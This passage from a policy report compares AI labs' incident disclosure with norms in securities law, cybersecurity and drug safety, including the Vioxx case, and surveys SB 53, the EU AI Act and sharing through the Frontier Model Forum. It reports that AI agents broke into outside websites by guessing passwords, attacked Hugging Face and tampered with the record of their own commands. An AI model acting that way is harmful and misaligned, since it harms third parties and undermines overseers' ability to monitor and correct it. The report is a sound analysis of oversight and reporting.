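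Lawyers have good reasons for this, since the four days leave little time to investigate and plaintiffs can use every sentence. But saying too little can also be expensive. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC a total of nearly $7 million over descriptions of earlier break-ins that the agency considered misleading. Avaya had disclosed that hackers accessed a "limited number" of emails but left out at least 145 files that it knew they had also accessed. Unisys had described such attacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that it had suffered two. Omitting known facts and presenting a past event as only a possibility are both familiar forms of framing.

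The rule was written for investors, so it would have done little about the AI incidents of 2026. It covers events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. When Gemini guessed its way into three other companies' websites, it did not endanger Google's own systems, and three small break-ins are hardly material to a company of Google's size.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

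Jack Cable's objection to Google was that the norms of vulnerability disclosure didn't fit what Gemini had done. Bot Mutiny reports that Adkins, describing Google's response to the break-ins, mentioned its security team's "long track record of reporting" issues. The team does have that record, and Project Zero is the best part of it, but it consists of reports of software flaws. Delaying disclosure of a software flaw protects users until the patch arrives, because an attacker who learns of the flaw before then can use it against everyone who runs the product.

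Nobody could have used the news that Gemini had guessed passwords during a test to attack Google's customers. There was also no patch to wait for, because when developers retrain a model or change its instructions, the bad behaviour usually happens less often but doesn't disappear. If developers had to wait for a complete fix before publishing, they might never publish.

The incidents of 2026 also included ordinary technical faults, for which the norms work well. It helps to separate them:

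| What went wrong | Could attackers exploit the news? | Is there a repair to wait for? | Whom a delay mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in JFrog's software, which OpenAI's models used | Yes | Yes, a patch | Everyone who runs the software |
| Weak passwords at the companies that models entered | Yes, if the companies are named | Yes, within days | The companies |
| Open internet connection in Irregular's tests | Hardly | Yes, a change of settings | Irregular and its customers |
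| A model's decision to attack or carry on | Rarely | Not a single one | Mostly the developer |

A lab could therefore publish what its model did without naming a victim or giving the details of a flaw. The exceptions in the last row are accounts that would teach people how to make a released model attack someone. In those cases, a lab could leave out the exact instructions.

Google's silence seems to fit only part of the rules it applies to other companies. The silence lasted seven weeks, from the end of July to 18 September, which is well within Project Zero's 90-day limit. But since 2025 Project Zero has also announced within a week that a problem exists and whose product it concerns. If Google had done the same for Gemini, the public would have heard about the problem in early August.

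Labs' one better argument for delay is that early explanations are often wrong, as Anthropic's was in July and Microsoft's crash story was. This justifies waiting to explain an incident, but not waiting to report it.

The comparison with cybersecurity fails in two other ways. First, Project Zero can put pressure on Microsoft because anyone can buy Windows and inspect it, but many of the models in the 2026 incidents were unreleased, or ran with safeguards switched off, in tests that only the lab and its supplier could see. A competitor can't set a 90-day deadline for a failure it can't discover. Second, the outsiders who do know about AI failures are mostly suppliers, evaluators and victims, and suppliers have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

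The other difference is who counts as the victim. A bank that reports a break-in to its ISAC is describing a crime against itself, which makes it fairly easy for lawmakers to grant protection and for competitors to sympathise. In most of the 2026 cases, the lab's own model was the intruder. Hugging Face could easily have reported the attack under the existing system, but OpenAI had much more to explain. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' closest equivalent to an ISAC, are in OpenAI's position more often than in Hugging Face's. A better comparison may be an industry whose products sometimes injure users, and whose companies have to report the injuries even when they doubt the product was the cause.

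## How do drug-safety rules limit self-serving accounts?

A drug company may be convinced that a patient who had a stroke while taking its medicine would have had one anyway, but it still has to report the stroke. Regulators then look for patterns across many reports, so nobody has to rely on the company's opinion of a single case.

### From one sick patient to a warning

In the United States, the duty to report comes from section 314.80 of the federal drug regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR). It covers any harmful event associated with use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". If an event is both serious (such as a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect) and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label), the company must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it. All other events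 go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

The EU's equivalent, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), requires companies to report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, even if the label already mentions it, and non-serious ones within 90 days. A reaction counts as suspected if a doctor or patient suspects it, even if the company disagrees. A reform of EU medicines law, published on 3 December 2026, will mostly apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

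An American drug-safety report must give the patient's age and sex, the dose, the dates, the lot number and any other medicines. It must also say whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when they started again. Those two facts help an outsider judge the cause without relying on the company. The company's analysis goes in the periodic report, so the FDA usually has the facts of an urgent case before it has the company's explanation. Anthropic's July post gave the facts and the explanation together, and the company had to withdraw the explanation six weeks later.

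The FDA knew that companies would hesitate to send in such reports for fear of prosecution and lawsuits, as Law Journal Newsletters (2013) explains. Under the rule, therefore, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. Companies can still be sued, and Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS* warns drug makers that plaintiffs' experts can use the FDA's public database too. Staying silent is also risky, because the FDA may withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to keep records and report.

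The reports go into shared databases. In March 2026, the FDA began merging the American one, FAERS, with its databases for vaccines, medical devices and other products into a single system, AEMS. The old databases together received about 6 million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports as they arrive, rather than quarterly as the old databases did.

EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) database, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Anyone can look up the totals for a substance. Companies can also download individual cases that other companies have submitted about a substance they both sell, according to *EMA clarification on the download of SARs from EudraVigilance*. But rivals don't see everything. When the FDA opened its first public dashboard in 2017, it left out the written descriptions of individual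 cases, which were available only through a freedom-of-information request, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

Regulators search the databases for signals, which are signs worth investigating that a medicine may be causing a particular harm. In 2025 EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, all concerning substances in medicines with EU-wide approval. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, including some for medicines with only national approval. EudraVigilance data contributed to about 85% of the 60.

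A safety concern about one drug can quickly lead to a review of its competitors. If a European government is considering suspending a medicine over a safety concern, it must start an urgent review, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) must then check whether other products in the same class share the danger. If they do, EMA must include them in the review and announce which substances it covers. A competitor can't keep its own drug out of the review merely by stressing how different it is.

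### Who may claim to be safer

American law also restricts what a company may say about a rival. The rule in LegalFix's *Prescription-drug advertisements* bars an advertisement from suggesting that a drug is safer than another unless "substantial evidence" demonstrates the difference. This normally means well-controlled clinical trials. The ban covers claims made "directly or by implication", so a company can't get around it by quoting a published study and leaving readers to draw the conclusion.

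Selective comparisons are a problem even when each statement is true. According to Pink Sheet, an FDA official once told a professional meeting that the agency would expect an advertisement that picked out one advantage over a competing drug to mention the competitor's advantages too. Anthropic's list of differences from OpenAI would not have met that expectation, because it left out the one that favoured OpenAI.

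Experiments described by RAPS provide some evidence that the restriction is needed. Consumers who saw an advertisement with a comparative claim rated the drug as less dangerous than those who saw one without it (an average of 3.98 versus 4.90 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also thought the drug worked better.

The FDA sent Novartis a warning letter over a promotional card suggesting that its dementia drug Exelon was safer than the evidence showed, according to FDAnews' *Companies Must Focus on Substantial Evidence in Ads, Former FDA Official Says*.

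A company can't rely on the side-effect databases alone for its evidence. The FDA warns that the reports can't show how often a side effect occurs, and that the data by themselves don't indicate how safe a drug is. Many reports are duplicates or incomplete, and nobody has verified them. The FDA notes elsewhere that publicity and how long a drug has been on sale also affect how many reports come in.

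In an invented example, two companies sell drugs that sometimes cause serious bleeding. The first runs a telephone line for patients and asks doctors about bleeding at every visit, while the second does neither.

| | Drug A (candid company) | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Actual cases of serious bleeding | 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 1,500 (3 in 1,000) |
| Share of cases reported | 30% | 5% |
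| Reports in the database | 300 | 75 |
| Reports per 10,000 patients | 3 | 1.5 |

Drug B is three times as dangerous as Drug A, but Drug A has four times as many reports. Even after dividing by the number of patients, Drug A still looks twice as dangerous. Reports per patient equal the true rate of harm multiplied by the share of cases that reach the database, and Drug A's maker has raised that share by being candid. Drug B will look safer as long as its share is less than a third of Drug A's.

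European companies must include in their periodic reports sales figures and an estimate of the number of people exposed to a drug, but these figures don't show what share of side effects gets reported. A common, more refined method checks whether a side effect makes up an unusually large part of a drug's reports. *Can disproportionality analysis of post-marketing case reports be used for comparison* argues that this method can help find new dangers but can't show doctors which of two drugs is safer.

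Investors don't always heed such warnings. Biotech shares fell the day after the FDA opened its dashboard in 2017 because investors had found reports about the companies' drugs, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Launches Public Dashboard for Adverse Event Reporting System*, which cites CNBC. The FDA had already been releasing the same data every quarter.

The usual solution is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which drug and researchers look equally hard for side effects in both groups. This makes the side-effect counts comparable, but the company can still choose how to explain them.

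### How Merck explained the heart attacks on Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its main selling point was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to prove it. The trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. In November 2000, Claire Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Vioxx had cut serious stomach problems by about half.

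But more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, 17 compared with 4 in groups of nearly the same size. The article gave these figures as percentages, 0.4% and 0.1%, and described heart attacks as less common with naproxen. It reported a relative risk of 0.2, naproxen's risk divided by that of Vioxx. Dividing the other way would have shown that the risk with Vioxx was more than four times as high as with naproxen. Both ratios contain the same information, but the published one presents naproxen as the drug with the unusual effect.

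Merck explained the result by saying that naproxen had protected the heart. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. The trial couldn't settle the question because it had no placebo group, since people with painful arthritis can't reasonably go without treatment for months. The heart attack counts would have looked the same whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

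In a private email in March 2000, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. Merck later maintained that its scientists had changed their minds after studying the evidence on naproxen.

In public, Merck was far more confident than its evidence allowed. In May 2001 it issued a press release with a headline confirming the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx. That September, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter calling the claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of the heart attacks in VIGOR. The agency agreed that Merck's theory about naproxen was possible, but objected that the company had not told doctors that the theory was hypothetical, or that Vioxx itself might be causing clots. This standard is useful for any account of a failure because a regulator can apply it before anyone knows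 the true cause.

The published count also left out three patients on Vioxx who had suffered heart attacks, which would have brought the total to 20. Merck had given the FDA the full count in October 2000, a month before the article came out, and the FDA made it public the following February.

In December 2005 the journal's editors, Gregory Curfman, Stephen Morrissey and Jeffrey Drazen, published an expression of concern, a formal warning that readers may not be able to rely on an article. They wrote that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after the trial's cutoff date for counting heart problems. The editors were not satisfied, partly because the cutoff for stomach problems, where Vioxx did well, was a month later. The journal had its own interests to protect, since it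 had sold more than 900,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

Leaving out the three cases made Merck's explanation more believable, because naproxen's true benefit could then plausibly have been as small as aspirin's. Aspirin usually prevents between a fifth and a third of heart attacks. VIGOR had so few cases that chance could have exaggerated naproxen's apparent benefit. A rough calculation from the published count of 17 against 4 gives a 95% confidence interval that starts at a reduction of about 30%, which is within aspirin's range. With the full count of 20 against 4, the interval starts at about 40%, which is above it.

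A trial with a placebo group finally tested whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen had been preventing them. Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo to see whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by clots was nearly twice as high on Vioxx, with 46 people affected compared with 26 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, and Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale on 30 September 2004.

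Naproxen may still explain part of the larger gap in VIGOR, although a big 2013 pooled analysis of trials found no clear sign that it protects the heart. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from the risk in trials and the number of prescriptions.

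Competitors then presented the evidence in their own favor too. Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, a drug of the same type, responded to the withdrawal by stressing that its completed studies had found no increased heart risk. Less than three months later, a trial led by the US National Cancer Institute found that people taking Celebrex had two to three times as many serious heart problems as people on placebo. In April 2005 the FDA told the makers of Celebrex and all the older prescription painkillers in the same broad family, including naproxen, to add a prominent heart-risk warning to their labels. It also asked Pfizer to withdraw another drug, Bextra, which could also cause severe skin reactions.

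### What the system misses

The rules on reporting and advertising did not stop Merck from selling Vioxx for four and a half years after the company first saw the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial. The label did not describe the heart attacks until April 2002, because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The agency could not order safety changes to labels until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

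Individual reports would have helped little in this case. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Reports work best for rare and striking reactions, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person.

Most side effects also never reach a database. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some of the studies, but not in those from hospitals. Companies aren't mainly to blame, since doctors and patients usually report voluntarily and a company can pass on only the reactions it is told about.

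But companies sometimes miss reporting deadlines. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million urgent reports that the FDA received from drug makers between 2004 and 2014. About 10% were late, and lateness was more common when the patient had died. Fatal cases may take longer to investigate, though the rule doesn't allow extra time for that. The pattern is also consistent with companies being reluctant to report their worst news.

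After an inspection in early 2025, FDA (2026) warned Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, that it had failed to develop proper written procedures for handling side-effect reports. According to RAPS, the letter cited three deaths among people taking semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, one of them a suicide, but the agency did not tie the deaths to the drug. Kartal Allen (2026) reports that Novo had "invalidated" one of the deaths. The rule is meant to stop companies from making this sort of judgement about which deaths count. Novo said it would address the FDA's concerns "expeditiously and holistically", according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026).

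The letter came more than a year after the inspection. In theory the FDA could withdraw approval, but that would take a drug away from millions of people who benefit from it, so a company with a popular product may not take the threat very seriously.

The American rule also has an exception under which the company's opinion counts. If an event happens during a study of a drug already on sale, the company has to send an urgent report only if it concludes there is "a reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The exception is practical because many people in a large study will fall ill for unrelated reasons. But it relies on the company's judgement in the kind of research that best reveals common harms.

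Sponsors often report trial results late or not at all. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 36% had not reported at all. Drug companies complied more often than universities, perhaps because companies employ staff to deal with regulators.

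Even results that reach the regulator can be misleading. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal (2008) used documents from the Vioxx lawsuits to study two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of all deaths showed 34 among patients on Vioxx and 12 among those on placebo. Three months later, the company sent the FDA an analysis that counted deaths only while patients were taking the drug or shortly afterwards. It showed a much smaller gap, with 29 deaths against 17. Merck denied misleading anyone. Both ways of counting are legitimate, so regulators prefer companies to choose one before they see the results.

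### Why drugs are easier to monitor than AI models

Every Vioxx tablet of a given strength contained the same amount of the same molecule, so reports of heart attacks in different countries were evidence about the same product. An AI model's behaviour depends much more on its setup. OpenAI's models, for example, were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and harness from the company's customer products. Reports about a model would be hard to combine unless each one recorded the setup, and the lab might replace the model before enough reports had accumulated.

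Patients are also easier to count than uses of a model. A test run can last a few minutes or 34 hours, and can involve one agent or hundreds. A lab that splits its tests into shorter runs will have a lower rate of incidents per run even if its models haven't changed.

Drug companies can't control who notices a side effect. A patient's family, doctor and hospital all know about a death, and any of them can report it without the company's permission. In the 2026 tests, the lab and its supplier often had the only records, and some of the organisations the models broke into didn't know anything had happened. A duty to pass on every report achieves little if nobody outside knows enough to make one.

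The FDA also has more leverage, because nobody can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Merck sent the agency the VIGOR data because it wanted permission to describe the drug's stomach benefits on the label, and the same data included the heart attacks. An AI lab needs no such permission to advertise a new model, so it has no comparable reason to give a regulator the results needed to check its explanation.

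## What must AI labs report now, and what do they share with each other?

California and the EU already require AI labs to report some of their failures, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws are narrower than the rule for drug companies, which covers every serious and unexpected event whatever its cause. A lab has to report an incident only if it is severe enough, and the lab is usually the first to judge whether it is.

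California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's law is the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. The table lists the rules already in force.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Protection for the reporter |
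|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | From 2027, a yearly summary without names | Exempt from public-records requests, but no immunity from lawsuits |
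| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| EU code of practice | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The same | Nothing automatically | The same |

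New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may matter more than the deadlines, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing records for an outside reviewer.

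A report to California can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Those details answer part of the first of the seven questions another lab would ask, and hardly any of the other six. The form doesn't have to include the date the incident was discovered, although the 15-day reporting deadline runs from that date.

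Other labs will not see these reports anyway. The yearly summary will combine incidents and leave out names, trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined the office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

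### Why California didn't count the Hugging Face attack

California said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of SB 53 largely explains this. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack.
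- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model can count, so the attack was the right kind of event but far too small.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
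- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count in a test designed to bring out such deception.

The deception category comes closest to applying, because some agents had tampered with the record of their commands. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and METR described the tampering as small and obvious. California's reading of the law is therefore easy to defend, even though the law did not cover the best-known failure of the year.

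A different definition might have covered it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, a model acting on its own without a user's request could count as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm never happened. Pho reports that Wiener thinks the state should have adopted SB 1047.

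OpenAI also asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face attack. A wider reporting duty would apply to OpenAI's competitors as well as to OpenAI, so the request is consistent with both a real change of mind and an interest in making rivals disclose as much as OpenAI had.

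Falling below the threshold didn't protect OpenAI from state legal action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November, he sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The reporting rules would not have prevented this legal action. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it lets the attorney general share them with other parts of government and leaves existing legal claims intact.

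SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A lab may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An engineer who revealed that a lab had not disclosed a small break-in would probably not be covered, because the lab broke no rule by withholding it. California's older whistleblower law might still protect the engineer.

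### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths or billion-dollar threshold for reporting an incident, and serious harm to property can be enough. The code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, specifically mentions cyberattacks.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. It is also unclear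 how much harm counts as "serious".

OpenAI had good reason to report in either case. The attack was already public, so a confidential report revealed little, and failing to send a required one could bring a large fine. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, which for a large lab is far more than California's maximum of $1 million.

That reasoning is weaker for incidents nobody knows about. Euractiv found that OpenAI sent no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, the software registry, or about the German-language website that its agents used as a message board. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

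Sources appear to conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German website case. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who, when discussing the website, said that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, so the spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

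The AI Office can also demand more than a lab volunteers. It sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The office gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the attack, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

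A full report under the code of practice would be much more useful to other labs than California's form. The report covers the chain of events, the model involved, the safeguards that failed, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. The lab can send a first report quickly, update it every four weeks while the incident continues, and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule would have suited Anthropic, whose first explanation lasted about six weeks. But the report goes to officials, so engineers at other labs learn nothing from it unless the reporting lab or the AI Office passes it on.

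### The federal government's requests

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer writes. "Immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the table, but the demand isn't a statute with a definition and a penalty, so a lab that waits a month does not clearly break a law.

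The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, which also cover near misses. Their definition of a control incident is much wider than California's because it does not require harm to anyone or any effect outside the company. The Hugging Face attack easily meets it, as do most of the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

The last three practices, all on reporting, are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want labs to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and to agree on severity scores in advance. A lab would then find it harder to decide after an incident that it was too minor to mention. Hoefer adds that the guidance covers tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a report after the incident.

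Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' advice the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the environments where labs test models. In early November, NIST published a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. The remaining work listed in the report includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

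That second item matters because none of the reporting duties described here clearly falls on a supplier. Irregular had the widest view of the problem, since it knew in late July about cases at several labs. SB 53 places the duty to report on developers, though Irregular could have reported the incidents to California as a member of the public if they had been severe enough.

### What the labs tell one another

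The main private channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and attempts to corrupt training data
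- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, hacking and acting autonomously

The Forum has no category for a lab's own failures. A lab could probably report a break-in by its model as evidence of a dangerous capability, since the list of those includes hacking and autonomy. But the report could describe what the model was able to do and omit how long the lab took to notice. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities and threats mostly involve outsiders attacking a model, so they hardly fit the incidents of 2026.

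The Frontier Model Forum said in a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It reported in May that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave neither the number of notices nor an example that an outsider could check. The Forum also planned to bring in non-member labs.

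There is little sign that this channel helped during the incidents of July and August. Anthropic said it had acted on OpenAI's public post, and Irregular and AISI alerted OpenAI to its other cases. Members may have exchanged private notices that nobody has mentioned. But Anthropic used a blog post to urge other labs to review their records, which suggests that it didn't regard the Forum as enough.

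The Frontier Model Forum argued in its May brief that labs should generally share near misses and early warnings voluntarily, not be required to report them. It said that too many minor reports could hide the important ones, and that labs would share less if telling a competitor about a problem meant they also had to tell a regulator. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Forum's members benefit if they are accepted, and the Forum's own agreement doesn't name near misses as something to share. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a think tank, instead recommends extending reporting rules to near misses.

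The agreement lets members use the information only for safety or security, and only for listed purposes such as improving safeguards, testing models, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. A salesperson at one lab therefore shouldn't be able to use another lab's confidential admission to win a customer. This restriction is one of the few rules anywhere that directly discourage labs from exploiting each other's failures, and it works only because the admissions stay private.

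### How competition law limits sharing

The Forum says it designed its procedures to comply with antitrust law. American and European laws restrict agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and sharing sensitive information such as future prices, output or product plans can be part of such an agreement. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans.

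An account of an AI failure can be hard to separate from a lab's business plans. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company later paused some of its training. If it had privately told rivals how long the pause would last, they would have learned something about when to expect its next product. An agreement among labs to delay new models until they had fixed a problem would be riskier still, even if the reason was safety.

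Labs can avoid most of the risk under competition law by sharing what a model did, under what conditions and which safeguards failed, while leaving out release dates and customers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may also protect some of this sharing. Labs still have reason to be careful in private conversations with each other. But competition law is a poor excuse for not publishing the facts of a past failure, because publication reveals them to customers and regulators as well as rivals.

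### Promises and plans

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster, with targets of six and twelve business days. It disclosed further cases in the same post, Euractiv reports. The longer target is about 16 calendar days, close to California's 15-day deadline, but the framework covers misalignment without requiring 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. If Google had adopted the same targets and learned of Gemini's break-ins on 31 July, the longer target would have fallen on 18 August, a month before The Wall Street Journal published the story.

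Anthropic has promised to set criteria for regularly publishing incidents. These could help readers compare labs, because the number of incidents a company reports means little unless readers know which ones it leaves out. That depends on Anthropic setting the criteria before it knows which incidents they will expose.

Neither promise has a penalty of its own, but SB 53 offers a way to enforce them. Every large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million for not following it. Targets in a blog post are easier to abandon, but California could probably hold OpenAI to them if the company wrote them into its framework.

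Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A common reporting standard could make it harder for each lab to report only the details that suit it.

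The labs modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA's strength comes largely from the government. Most firms that deal with the public have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. The AI labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The version they now plan would have no government oversight, and nobody has said what powers it would have. A lab that disliked a ruling might leave. The lack of public supervision would also weaken the authority's position if a smaller competitor complained that the largest labs had written standards to keep it out.

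### Which kinds of framing the rules affect

Most of these rules govern when a lab reports and to whom, so they mainly affect silence and delay, and even there their effect is limited. Google seems correct that it had no duty under SB 53 to publish Gemini's break-ins, and a lab can meet every deadline in the table without the public hearing anything. The fixed deadlines also start when a lab discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. They would not have shortened the seven months between Anthropic's break-in in January and its discovery in August, and they never start if a lab never searches its records.

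The rules do less to test a lab's claim that it discovered an incident itself. A lab could tell California that an incident happened in May and tell its customers that its own team found it, without telling either that a supplier had called about it first. The federal practices would leave better evidence, because tamper-resistant logs would let an investigator check when the first alert appeared and who saw it. However, those practices are voluntary, and readers without access to the logs still couldn't check the lab's account.

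The EU code and the federal guidance address blame more fully. Under both, a lab should look for root causes, and the code also covers failed safeguards, so a report that identified only a supplier's misconfiguration would be incomplete. But a lab can send that analysis to the AI Office and still emphasise the supplier in its public post.

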